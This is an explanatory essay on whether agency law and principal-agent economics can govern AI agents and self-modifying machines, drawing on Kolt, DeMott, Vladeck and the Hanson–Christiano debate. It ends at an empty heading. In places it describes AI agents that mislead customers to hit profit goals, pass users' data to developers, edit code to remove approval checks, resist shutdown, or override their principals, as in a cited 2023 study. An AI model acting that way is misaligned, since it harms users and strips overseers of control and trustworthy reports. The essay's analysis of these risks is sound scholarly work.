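# Principal-agent problems between people and self-modifying machines, and whether public and private law can handle them

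## How law controls people who act for others

A principal-agent problem arises when one person, the principal, relies on another to do something and cannot fully see how the other does it. Clients are principals to their lawyers, shareholders to the managers of their company, and voters to the politicians they elect. The delegate, whom economists call the agent, usually knows more about the work than the principal and has other interests, so the work may be done late, badly, or to the delegate's advantage. Judges and legislators have dealt with this problem for centuries, and large parts of company, employment and constitutional law exist because of it.

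Those rules were designed for people and for organisations that people run. Firms and governments now give some of the same work to AI agents, which are software that plans and carries out tasks with little human direction. Some of that software changes after its release by storing memories, learning from use, or rewriting its own code. Lawyers disagree about whether private law (contract, company law, liability for harm) and public law (the rules on government power) can handle such delegates. All sides argue by comparing them with human delegates.

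### Why delegates are hard to control

*Agency Problems, Legal Strategies, and Enforcement* (Armour, Hansmann and Kraakman, 2009) defines the agency problem broadly, as arising whenever one party's welfare depends on what another party does. The problem gets worse as the task grows more complex and the delegate needs more discretion. For example, a principal will find it harder to monitor someone running a bank than someone digging a ditch.

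The principal's ignorance takes two forms, which Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, named hidden action and hidden information. With hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the delegate does and can infer it only roughly from the result, because luck affects the result too. Shareholders who see low profits, for example, cannot tell whether a lazy manager or a recession caused them. With hidden information, the principal may see every action and still be unable to judge it, because the delegate acted on facts that the principal lacks. In Arrow's example, the people who run a factory in a planned economy know how much it could produce and have good reason to give the planners a lower figure.

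*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) assumes that principal and delegate each pursue their own interest, and defines agency costs as the sum of three costs. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on keeping the delegate in line, through budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as well as inspection. Bonding costs are what the delegate spends on reassuring the principal, for instance on a guarantee to compensate the principal for certain losses. The residual loss is the money the principal still loses, after both have spent what they sensibly can, because the delegate's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best. If a shop owner pays 10 a year for an audit, the hired manager pays 3 for a policy that covers missing stock, and the manager's long lunches still cost the shop 7, the agency costs are 20.

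Nobody reduces that figure to zero. An owner who has cut the cost of the lunches to 7 will not spend another 8 on cameras to eliminate them, so even a well-designed arrangement leaves some disloyalty. Delegates often gain from supervision too because, as Armour and colleagues point out, principals pay more for work they can trust. Jensen and Meckling offer their theory as an explanation of why managers voluntarily hire independent auditors.

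### The law of agency

Economists use "principal" and "agent" so broadly that Arrow treats a careless driver as the agent and the person the driver hits as the principal, which no lawyer would do. The law of agency covers a much smaller group of relationships, and its standard American definition is in section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). A Restatement is a summary of judge-made law by a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. It binds nobody by itself, but DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, credits the three versions, of 1933, 1958 and 2006, with making the law of the American states more uniform. In the United Kingdom, a treatise now in its twenty-third edition dominates the field, as Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes.

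Section 1.01 describes agency as a "fiduciary relationship" that arises when one person shows agreement that another shall act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the other agrees to do so. Either of them may be a company or a government. Control means more than influence. The principal can give new instructions along the way and, DeMott explains, can end the legal agent's authority at any time, even where that breaks a contract. If an agreement sets one party up to take legally binding steps for the other, under the other's control, American courts will find an agency whatever the parties call themselves, and will impose its duties even if a clause disclaims them. The word "agent" in "AI agent" likewise has no legal effect.

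In dealings with outsiders, the law treats an agent as an extension of the principal. Suppose a shop's owner privately forbids the manager to order more than 1,000 worth of stock, and the manager orders 5,000 worth from a supplier unaware of the limit. The manager lacked actual authority, which depends on what the manager reasonably believes the owner wants, but had apparent authority, which depends on what the supplier reasonably believes because of the owner's conduct, such as putting the manager in charge of the shop. So the shop must pay. Facts the manager learns also count as the owner's knowledge if they matter to the job. Lawyers use the term attribution for treating one person's act or state of mind as another's.

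The legal agent owes the principal a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to act loyally and carefully in the principal's interest. Under the Restatement's rules on loyalty, the legal agent may not use the position to take a benefit from a third party, deal with the principal on behalf of an opponent, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or secrets for other purposes. The principal can consent to any of these, but the consent is valid only if the legal agent has acted in good faith and disclosed the material facts. The legal agent must also stay within the authority granted and obey lawful instructions.

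The duty of loyalty also lets the principal write fewer instructions. No owner can write instructions for every contingency, and DeMott describes the fiduciary duty as the benchmark by which a legal agent must read the instructions that do exist, so a gap in them does not leave the agent free to do as it likes. But contracts can limit where the duty applies. An auction house is the seller's legal agent, yet its standard terms let it cancel the sale of a painting against the seller's wishes if it believes in good faith that it may be liable to the buyer for naming the wrong artist. DeMott, in *Relationships of Trust* (2015), calls it a troublesome question whether ordinary employees owe the duty. Under the Restatement, they do, because every employee is a legal agent.

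People injured by an employee may also have a claim against the employer. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A bakery is liable if its driver runs a red light on the delivery round and injures someone. It is not liable if the driver takes the van out on a Sunday to settle a private quarrel, because the Restatement excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Under this rule, a legal agent counts as an employee if the principal has the right to direct how the work is done as well as what it should achieve. A plumber whom the bakery calls in for the day normally does not count as an employee.

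### Managers and politicians

Shareholders and voters face the agency problem on a large scale. Jensen and Meckling said it occurs in "governmental authorities and bureaus", among other places. Armour and colleagues, writing about company law, list ten legal strategies that they think can protect nearly any vulnerable principal. Some constrain the delegate directly, through rules and standards of conduct or through terms for entering and leaving the relationship. Others give the principal powers to appoint, dismiss, propose and veto, or they change what the delegate stands to gain. Most of the ten strategies have a counterpart in politics.

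| Control | Shareholders over managers | Voters and legislatures over politicians and officials |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and removal | Votes for directors, who hire and dismiss managers | Elections; confirmation and removal of some officials |
| Duties of conduct | Fiduciary duties of loyalty and care | Constitutional limits, fair procedure, duties to give reasons |
| Inspection | Compulsory disclosure, independent auditors | Public auditors, committee hearings, access to records |
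| Approval | Votes on mergers and changes to the charter | Votes on laws and budgets; some referendums |
| Reward | Shares and bonuses | Re-election and promotion; salaries mostly fixed |
| Courts | Lawsuits by shareholders, often on the company's behalf | Judicial review, in which courts annul unlawful decisions |
| Exit | Sale of the shares | Emigration |

A rule of conduct works only if a court or regulator can verify what the delegate did. Dismissal needs no such proof, so shareholders may vote out a director because of a bad impression. But they have to act together, and ten thousand small shareholders seldom do. Armour and colleagues expect rules and standards to look more attractive than votes when principals are scattered.

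Company law also relies on other people to check managers. Regulators bring cases, shareholders sue, and auditors and lawyers, whose participation a transaction usually needs, risk penalties if they let a fraud through. An auditor is useful to shareholders only while it has little to gain from pleasing the managers, and consulting contracts with the same company can compromise its independence. Fama and Jensen (1983) argued that large companies, partnerships, mutuals and nonprofits share a design in which one group proposes and carries out decisions and another approves and monitors them. Constitutions follow much the same design when ministers draft a budget, a legislature votes on it and a public auditor reviews the spending afterwards.

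Voters are weaker principals than shareholders. A shareholder who distrusts the managers can sell, and if enough others do the same, the share price falls and the managers are more likely to be replaced in a takeover. Shareholders also mostly want a higher return, while voters want incompatible things and so often have no shared standard for judging whether a politician is disloyal. The law does not treat politicians as voters' legal agents either. Courts can make a director who diverts company money pay it back, but a minister who breaks an election promise owes nobody compensation and risks only losing the next election.

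The United States Supreme Court took a strict view of who acts for the public in *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013). Californians had voted to amend the state constitution, and state officials declined to defend the amendment in federal court. The campaigners who had proposed it tried to defend it themselves, but the majority did not let them. As DeMott recounts, the campaigners owed California no fiduciary duty, and neither the state nor its citizens controlled how they ran the case, so they lacked the most basic features of a legal agent.

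Between elections, the law relies heavily on procedure to control officials. A legislature cannot watch the thousands of decisions that officials make under its statutes, so it requires them to publish proposals, hear the people affected and give reasons. Those people then do much of the monitoring, because they can challenge a decision in court. American judges may set aside a decision that is arbitrary or that the statute does not permit, and they often send it back for the official to decide again. The duty to give reasons directly addresses hidden information by making officials record facts and grounds that nobody else could see, although an official can still write down respectable reasons for a decision made from other motives. Whether an official may delegate such a decision to a machine is a separate question of public law.

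### The arithmetic of deterrence

Many of these controls ultimately rely on the threat of punishment, and economists have a simple way to work out how large the punishment must be. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, start with the case where a fine is certain, so a person breaks the rule only if the gain exceeds the fine. Detection is rarely certain, so Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, multiplies the punishment by its probability. A fine of 1,000 dollars with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters roughly as much as a certain fine of 100 dollars.

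Suppose a manager can gain 100 by cheating the company, and the company catches one cheat in four. The penalty must exceed 400 to deter the manager, because the expected penalty is only a quarter of the full one. If the manager owns only 200, a court can order a payment of 400 but will collect only 200. The company must then catch more than half of cheats for the expected penalty to exceed 100. To more than double its detection rate, it has to spend more on audits and inspectors, and this spending is a monitoring cost in Jensen and Meckling's sense.

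These figures assume that the manager has already spent the 100, or took it in a form that a court cannot recover, such as idleness. Polinsky and Shavell make the same simplification. If the court can also seize the gain, the manager has 300 at stake and detection need only exceed one in three. If the court cannot seize the gain but can imprison the manager, who would give up 300 to avoid certain imprisonment, the total threat is 500. A one-in-four chance of that is an expected loss of 125, which is enough to deter. But prison costs the state money to run and takes years of the prisoner's life, while a fine only transfers money.

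Penalties have to rise with the seriousness of the offence, or they stop discouraging the worse offences. Stigler gives the example of a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars and so may as well take 5,000. An enforcer therefore can't simply replace inspectors with enormous penalties for every offence. Repeated cheating is slightly easier to catch. If each act carries an independent one-in-four risk of discovery, the chance of at least one discovery in three attempts is 1 − (3/4)³, or about 58 percent.

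The same reasoning supports vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for injuries their employees cause in the course of their work. The employer can often pay damages that the employee never could, and is also the one who can train, supervise and dismiss the employee.

The calculation depends on two assumptions that nobody needs to spell out for human managers. The first is that the delegate values something the law can take, which for people need not be money. Arrow observed that doctors' fees do not depend on whether the patient recovers, although a simple model of incentives would suggest they should. Much of doctors' motivation comes instead from professional ethics and reputation, which they can also lose. The second assumption is that someone can discover the conduct. If it is detected one time in a hundred, the penalty in the example must exceed 10,000, and no penalty is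 large enough if it is never detected.

Discovery also requires the principal to have some idea of what to look for. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, an essay written in collaboration with Tom Davidson, reports that the great majority of economists' models assume the principal knows every action open to the delegate. Most also assume enforceable contracts and a delegate who works for pay. The essay includes the economist Daniel Garrett's view that a model with an unaware principal is easy to write down. The principal rewards a result without knowing of a harmful way to reach it, and the delegate takes the harmful way. Garrett suspected that economists neglect this case because the conclusion follows so immediately. The essay treats pay as less of an obstacle, and proposes that computing power could replace wages when the delegate is an AI system. This would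 work only if the system in fact seeks more computing power, and only while somebody can withhold it. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, examines more broadly how far the economics and law of agency apply to such systems.

Another assumption is that whoever bears the penalty is whoever did the cheating, which is so obvious with people that it hardly counts as an assumption. Employees also change as they learn, forget, or grow bored or resentful, but they keep the same name and bank account, so a court does not have to establish which version of the employee signed the cheque.

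### Degrees of self-modification

A self-modifying machine is a system whose behaviour changes after release through learning, stored memory, or edits to its own code or its successors. The term covers very different degrees of self-modification. Most current AI agents are built around a language model, a program whose responses depend on a very large set of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training. Ordinary software around the model gives it instructions, storage and tools. Control depends on which of these parts can change, and whether anyone can see or undo the change. A hypothetical assistant that buys supplies for a company can illustrate each degree.

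**A fixed model** keeps the weights and surrounding software it had at release. The assistant may still answer the same request differently the second time, since such systems commonly choose their words partly at random, but a tester can run the identical system again a year later. This is the baseline, with no self-modification.

A **model with lasting memory** keeps the same weights, but the system writes notes to a store and consults them in later tasks. Kolt lists such memory, along with planning and tool use, among the standard resources developers build around a language model. After a month, the purchasing assistant has a note that a certain supplier always delivers on time, and it now favours that supplier, while an identical copy in another firm does not. People can read the notes, and deleting them restores the original behaviour.

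**A model that keeps learning in use** changes its weights in response to experience. Suppose the assistant adjusts its weights every night according to which purchases its users accepted. Each adjustment produces a large set of slightly different numbers, with no readable list of what changed. An investigator can examine the system that placed an order in March only if somebody saved a copy at the time.

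A system that **edits its own tools or code** rewrites the programs around the model, such as a script that sends every order above 1,000 to a human for approval. These edits are easier to inspect than changed weights because a programmer can compare the old code with the new. But an edit can also remove the check that would have alerted someone to it.

**The assistant may help build its successor** by preparing training data or writing part of the training program. Kolt cites research on the possibility that an AI agent could "train, fine-tune, or otherwise program another agent". The nearest human comparison is a subagent, whom a legal agent appoints to do part of the job. The Restatement allows this only where the legal agent has authority to appoint one, and it makes the legal agent responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. That rule relies on the first agent still being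 there to hold responsible, but a company may switch off the old assistant the day the new one starts.

One system can combine several of these, and they are not listed in order of danger. A single false note in memory, such as one that exempts a supplier's invoices from approval, could cost a company more money than a year of small changes to the weights would. Updates from the developer are different, because people decide what to change and when. The distinction is less clear if the developer retrains a model every week on records of its own use that nobody reads. A person has then decided that the system will change, but the system's past conduct largely determines how.

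## First view: the law has no framework for such machines

Kolt makes the fullest case that the law has a gap. Kolt applies the law and economics of agency to a new test of machine intelligence that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had proposed. In the test, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, but does not say how. Kolt concludes that agency law and economics describe the resulting problems well, though their usual remedies may fail when the agent is software.

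### Four problems in one instruction

Before handing over the money, the user has little way to find out whether a general-purpose AI agent can run a shop. Afterwards the user can see from the bank balance how much the agent made, but not whether it misled customers to make it. Kolt takes from computer science the point that a system pursuing a measurable goal tends to sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out. Honesty is much harder to measure than profit, so the aims the user could not write into the instruction are also the hardest to check later.

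Agency law deals with this information asymmetry through a duty to disclose. Under the Restatement, a legal agent must make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that it knows, or should know, the principal would want. A human manager who learns that a supplier sells counterfeit handbags has to tell the owner. Kolt objects that it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know", and that researchers are still working out whether such systems report their knowledge accurately. An AI agent might have forty complaints about counterfeits on file and mention only sales in its weekly summary. If a human manager did this, a court would ask what a competent manager would have noticed, but courts have no comparable experience of competent AI agents.

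The instruction also barely defines the agent's authority. It does not name a platform, a type of product or a group of customers, and it sets no limits on advertising. Under the Restatement, a legal agent should infer reasonably what the principal wants, and sometimes ask. A ban on illegal conduct would help an AI agent only a little, because many lawful ways to make money, such as charging more to customers who seem desperate, would still appal the user. Kolt suggests training AI agents to stay uncertain about their users' goals, so that they ask more often. But every question takes up the user's time, and a user who has to approve each listing would gain little from delegating the shop to an agent.

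Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that current AI agents pursue interests of their own. The more immediate danger is that they serve someone else's interests. Companies build them for profit, and an AI agent running the shop could give its developer the user's confidential sales figures to train the next model. The user may not suspect a conflict of interest. Kolt reports one proposal to presume an AI agent disloyal until it has explained how its actions served the user. He observes that making software loyal in the legal sense is more or less the alignment problem, the unsolved technical problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue what people want. A legislature could therefore impose a duty of loyalty that no developer knows how to fulfil.

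The AI agent may also delegate work. AutoGPT, an early AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4, could create other AI agents to help it. In the retail example, one sub-agent might set prices while another writes advertisements and hires human freelancers for the photographs. The Restatement lets a legal agent appoint a subagent if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. An instruction that mentions only money is weak evidence of consent, and a user with a phone can usually be reached. The rule also doesn't settle whether an AI sub-agent should report to the user or only to the AI agent that created it.

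Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, describe the supervising AI agent as a principal in its own right. It delegates subtasks to specialised agents that each have information it lacks. If their aims diverge from the supervisor's, the system produces something other than what the supervisor intended, a shortfall that Rauba and colleagues call agency loss. The retail user is then at the end of a chain of agency problems and knows less than anyone else in it. Switching off the supervising agent may not stop the sub-agents.

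### Why the usual remedies weaken

A shop owner would normally offer a human manager a share of the profits. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programming tells them to. Promising a machine a share therefore achieves nothing unless the developer has built it to value money. Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt also cites, points out that such a system would have a conflict of interest with every user it worked for, which is the problem agency law exists to solve.

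Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong fault. Human delegates tend to fail their principals through disloyalty, while AI agents often fail through incompetence, especially on tasks unlike those in their training. If the AI agent spends the $100,000 on winter coats in May because it has misread a sales chart, no bonus or fine would have prevented the mistake. People also make honest mistakes, though, and the Restatement requires legal agents to act with the care and competence normal in their line of work. So the law already has a standard for incompetence, but it has no way to make the software itself put more effort into a task.

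The speed and scale of AI agents make them hard to monitor. Suppose an AI agent changes 20,000 prices a day and the user hires someone to check them at 30 seconds each. In eight hours that person can check 960, or 4.8 percent. If an improper price change has a 4.8 percent chance of discovery, a penalty must exceed about 21 times the gain to deter it. The checker may also fail to recognise a bad decision, because the AI agent may act in ways that no human shopkeeper would. Kolt cites the scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price on the circularity of asking people to supervise systems built to outperform them.

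A second AI system could check the first as fast as it works, but it could also fail in the same ways, and a user who trusts it will look less often. Kolt does not treat monitoring as hopeless, however. Software can keep a complete log of its actions, which no employee does, and researchers can run experiments on it that they could not run on an employee. Developers can also read the intermediate reasoning that many AI agents write out, although that text may not reflect how the system actually reached its decision. The objection is therefore mainly that the records take a lot of work to read and are hard to understand.

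Enforcement is the weakest of the three. A principal can dismiss a disloyal legal agent, a court can impose penalties, and colleagues can shun the offender. Dismissing the AI agent, however, is expensive if the whole shop depends on it, and impossible if the system can resist being switched off. AI agents do not by default value money, liberty or reputation, so fines, prison and disgrace do not deter them. A developer could try to make the system value liberty, but Kolt warns that this would give it a reason to resist shutdown, one of the few controls that work without its cooperation.

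Kolt concedes in a footnote that corporations raise a similar difficulty, as Lawrence Solum pointed out in 1992. A company, like a program, feels no shame, yet courts routinely fine companies. Those fines work because the owners lose money and the managers may lose their jobs. An AI agent also has people behind it, in the firms that build and deploy it, so enforcement fails completely only if the penalty must fall on the machine itself.

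### A machine that is nobody's agent

In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) asks what happens when the people behind the machine have done nothing wrong. His example is HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and kills most of the crew. An employer is not liable for an employee's "frolic and detour", such as the bakery driver's Sunday quarrel. Vladeck argues by the same reasoning that HAL had become an agent "of no one" at some point before the killings. A human employee on a frolic can still be sued, but HAL has no legal personality. If its makers are not liable either, the victims' families have nobody to sue.

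The film is an awkward example for this argument, because conduct counts as a frolic only if the employee does not mean it to serve the employer. HAL, as Vladeck recounts, tells the surviving astronaut that the plan to disconnect it would jeopardise the mission. A human officer who killed for the sake of the mission would mean to serve the employer, however monstrous the method. Likewise, if the retail AI agent defrauded customers to reach $1 million, it would be breaking the rules to do what its user asked. The alignment literature that Kolt cites is mostly about harm of this kind, caused by pursuing the stated goal too zealously. The frolic rule fits such harm badly.

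Vladeck confines the new problem to a small class of accidents. If a design fault, a manufacturing fault or a missing warning caused the harm, settled product liability law applies. The machine's autonomy doesn't change that, though it may be a reason to demand more care. Vladeck thinks new law is needed only for harm that is "wholly untraceable and unattributable to the hand of man". He had driverless cars in mind and expected their own data to explain many crashes.

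For the remainder, Vladeck would have courts treat the accident itself as proof of a defect, even against strong evidence that there was none. American courts already draw such inferences, but only for failures of a kind that ordinarily result from a defect. Vladeck admits in a footnote that an otherwise inexplicable failure would probably not qualify, so existing law does seem to have a gap here. The manufacturer would also struggle to recover any of the money from its suppliers, since nobody could show which component was to blame. Vladeck therefore suggests that the companies that jointly designed and built the car should share the cost, as a kind of insurance imposed by the court.

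### What self-modification adds

Kolt's four problems would arise even with an AI agent that never changed, but self-modification makes the problem of authority considerably worse. Suppose the retail user tests the AI agent throughout January, is satisfied, and gives it the $100,000 on 1 February. By June it has five months of stored notes and has rewritten its own pricing program, so the system the user tested and authorized no longer exists in that form.

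Under agency law, an agent's authority ends when circumstances change so that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer consent. If a shop's owner goes bankrupt, for example, the manager should realise that an earlier order to expand no longer stands. With a self-modifying machine, the agent itself has changed, and the rule relies on the changed agent to recognise that its authority has ended. A modification that makes the agent less inclined to consult the principal also makes it less likely to conclude that it should stop.

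The user could avoid this problem by giving authority only to a specified version of the AI agent, through a contract or a technical setting. Any change would then suspend the agent until the user renewed its authority. This works for edits to code, which are discrete and readable, but it works badly for a system that adjusts its weights every night, because the user would have to renew the authority every day and would soon do so without checking the changes.

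The change poses less risk to outsiders. A supplier who deals with a human manager can rely on apparent authority, which depends on the owner's conduct, not the manager's state of mind. If courts reasoned the same way about software, a user who left the AI agent connected to the shop's account would have to pay for what it ordered in June. The problem is mainly between the user and the machine, because the user has lost control of it and can hold nobody accountable for that except, possibly, the developer.

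### Whether economic models apply to very capable AI

Kolt uses the economists' description of agency problems but doubts their remedies. A separate dispute is over whether the economists' models predict anything about AI systems more capable than the people they work for. It began when the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured substitutes for what people want, some of them come to seek influence, and people gradually lose control of society.

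The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this does not fit the large literature on agency. Agency rents are the extra reward a delegate can extract because the principal cannot see everything. Hanson finds it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the work. Suppose a human delegate produces 100 for the principal, of which 10 is lost to agency problems. If an AI system produced 200, about 20 would be lost, and the principal would keep 180 instead of 90. The principal would be worse off only if the loss rose above 110, more than eleven times the loss with the human delegate, for twice the output.

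According to Hanson, researchers have found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden information, noisy results and delegates who can easily coordinate with one another, but intelligence is not one of them. The standard models assume that delegates are perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely clever, yet still predict modest losses. Hanson doubts, for example, that a twelve-year-old monarch would on average do worse with cleverer advisers. Anyone who thinks AI is different should have to show why.

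Stuart Armstrong discusses the child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*. Richard III was the protector of the young Edward V of England, but deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, lost the throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. One reader objected that Armstrong had selected his examples and that advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too, so we would have to compare the rates to learn whether the gap in ability matters. That is a fair criticism of the examples, but it doesn't refute Armstrong's main point, which is that economists study delegates in places where courts and rivals punish serious betrayal, and the losses in their models are modest because of that punishment.

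Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson then searched the literature for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the delegate. Models that limit anyone's rationality usually limit both sides equally or make the principal the cleverer one, because economists mostly want to know how firms exploit customers and workers. A small change in a model's assumptions can also reverse its results. Christiano told them that the scenario does not involve unusually large rents. AI systems would grow rich on ordinary rents while people also grew richer, and the harm would come later, from conflict or from people's shrinking share of influence. Agency models measure how much a delegate extracts but don't cover what it does with the proceeds.

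Carlier and Davidson are less worried than Armstrong about enforcement. They expect people to stop using AI systems once it is clear that contracts with them are unenforceable. A reader of their essay doubted this, since users may accept small losses for larger gains and discover the serious problem too late. A comment under Hanson's post describes some experimental evidence of conflict between AI systems and their users, a 2023 study by Phelps and Ranson in which shopping assistants built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online task. Those models are several generations old, and the result does not show how large the losses would be in a real shop.

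Hanson seems right that greater capability does not by itself prove greater losses. But the reassuring models are based on the assumption that courts work, so they cannot show that courts will cope with AI agents.

### No ready-made framework, or no usable law

Kolt's own article contains the strongest objection to calling this a gap in the law. Its abstract describes agency theory and agency law as "robust analytic frameworks" for many of the challenges AI agents raise. Kolt also explains that the article uses agency law as a lens and does not examine how courts would apply it to AI agents. Most lawyers think courts could not apply it directly, and DeMott has compared such software to a typewriter. Kolt therefore shows that no existing body of rules fits the machine as a delegate, but does not show that a person injured by the machine has no claim.

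Kolt lists several rules that could support a legal framework for such machines. Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent, and a legislature or court could adopt a similar rule for those who design, deploy and oversee AI agents. The retail user who ignored forty complaints about counterfeits would be an easy case for liability. Kolt would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it, so it will often fall on the developer.

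Two existing rules could still let a careless firm escape liability. Liability for carelessness normally covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt questions whether that limit suits systems that behave so unpredictably. Agency law ties a principal's liability to control, so applying its rules unchanged to machines would reward users for supervising them less. But these are defects in particular rules, and courts and legislatures have changed such rules before.

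Claimants do not always need to understand the software, either. Casey (2020) points out in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that faulty software has killed people before, and that lawyers established fault without finding the faulty line of code. Eliza Mik, who reviewed Kolt's article for the journal Jotwell in 2025, agrees that the old frameworks "hit a wall" when the delegate is not human. But Mik regards AI agents as software, which has always failed at times to follow its users' instructions. Mik sees the real difficulty as the familiar problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that each can blame the others. Mik also asks when a tool becomes an actor, since a separate legal regime would depend on that line and Kolt does not say exactly where it falls.

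History gives some reason to doubt that courts will find nobody responsible. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) found that the law on autopilots and cruise control kept focusing on human responsibility even as machines took over more of the work. For that reason, they thought a legal crisis over driverless cars was unlikely. If courts treat AI agents the same way, an employee who monitors the automated shop has more reason to fear being blamed for its mistakes than to fear a gap in the law.

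## Second view: the machine is an instrument and its users already answer for it

In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), DeMott, who drafted the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* as its sole Reporter, argues that software does not become a legal agent by working on its own. Mik's largely approving review, *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), quotes the article's main claim that an AI agent is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and is the legal agent of neither. If DeMott is right, courts that look past a machine to the people behind it are applying existing law correctly.

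### Why software cannot be a legal agent

DeMott starts from the definition of agency as a consensual relationship between two persons. Software is not a person in law, so it cannot agree to act for anyone or owe anyone loyalty. Mik adds that a legal agent can be liable for losses it causes to the principal or outsiders, so it needs assets of its own, and a program has none. A legislature could give software legal personality, but software does not acquire it by becoming more complex or needing less supervision.

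The Restatement took this position in 2006. A comment to section 1.04 says that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Under the same comment, if a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the legal consequences for the user are the same as when any other instrument fails. Adrian McCullagh's *Silicon Agents* reaches the same conclusion for the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), "AI agent" is a functional label for something that cannot give legal assent, hold property or act as a trustee.

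The distinction between an agent and an instrument decides cases. Suppose a shop's human manager signs for a 90,000 delivery van that the owner never authorised. If the owner did nothing to suggest that the manager could buy vehicles, the owner need not pay. If the shop's purchasing software orders the van, the owner cannot plead that an agent exceeded its authority, because on this view there was no agent, and must rely on other rules, such as those on mistake. Vladeck's puzzle about HAL also disappears, since only a delegate can go on a "frolic", the legal term for departing from the principal's business.

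Classifying the machine as an instrument can reduce a company's liability for injuries. A bakery is vicariously liable for its driver's carelessness, but when a tool hurts someone, the owner is normally liable only for their own carelessness, and the manufacturer for a defect. A bakery that replaced its driver with software might therefore owe less for the same accident.

### Contracts that no human reviewed

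The instrument view works best for contracts, where American legislatures adopted it long ago. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, published the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in 1999, and every state except New York has enacted it. Under section 14, parties can form a contract through their programs "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did or the resulting terms. A party can also use a program to contract with a human customer.

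For example, a shop's software detects that mugs are running low and orders 400 at 5 each, and the supplier's software accepts. The shop now owes 2,000, even though everyone at both companies was asleep. A contract normally requires intention, and according to the official comments to the Act, that intention comes from programming and using the machine. The Act calls such programs "electronic agents", but the comments start from the general rule that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results.

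The drafters even considered self-modifying machines. In one comment, they quoted a 1996 article to describe programs that might "learn through experience, modify the instructions in their own programs" and said they expected courts to interpret the definition to include them. Comments do not bind courts, but this one is evidence against the claim that nobody foresaw such software.

Section 14 establishes only that a contract can be formed without human review. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms and what happens after a mistake. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of sales software that sells a product for half its value. A customer has a good case for keeping the bargain if they took the price for a discount, but a much weaker one if they knew it was an error. The paper also mentions a real company head whose AI customer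 service tools quoted wrong prices. He honoured those prices and kept testing the software to prevent further errors.

### What to borrow from agency law

DeMott would still apply parts of agency law by analogy. She suggests apparent authority could provide "anchor points for liability" when a company presents a tool to the public as able to act on its behalf. If a shop's chatbot promised a refund, the customer would not have to find out what the shop had programmed it to promise.

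Mik doubts that customers perceive a separate actor. Apparent authority requires the outsider to believe that an agent exists as well as a principal. Mik would not distinguish between Amazon and a shopping bot on its website, and a Canadian tribunal similarly treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's site. The doctrine fits even less well when the software is invisible to customers or deals only with other software. Mik also considers the doctrine redundant, because the user of a tool is liable without it.

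This objection is convincing for chatbots on a company's own website, but less so for AI agents that approach strangers. A supplier who receives emails from a shop's "Sam, purchasing assistant" may well believe that Sam is separate from the shop and wonder how much Sam may spend. The choice of doctrine could affect the result. If the shop has told the supplier that Sam's limit is 1,000, the supplier cannot reasonably believe that Sam may order 5,000 worth of stock, so apparent authority would not help the supplier. A simple rule that users answer for their tools might still make the shop pay.

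The rule that attributes a legal agent's knowledge to the principal is riskier to borrow. DeMott says it could cause problems if the law recognised AI agents as legal agents, because a user might be deemed to know everything the software had processed or could have inferred. She adds that the rule could also "simplify litigation" over systems that outsiders cannot inspect. Mik urges caution because the doctrine was made for knowledge in human brains, and engineers find it hard to extract what a neural network has stored in its weights.

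Both are partly right, because software holds information in different forms. The retail AI agent's forty complaints about counterfeit handbags are in a file that the user could have opened, so it seems fair to treat the user as knowing about them. The same system may also contain a trace of a news story about the supplier from its training data, a trace that neither the user nor the developer could have found by looking. A court could limit attribution to records that people can read, but even that would be a heavy burden on a small shop whose software reads 50,000 messages a month.

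### Agency law as a specification for engineers

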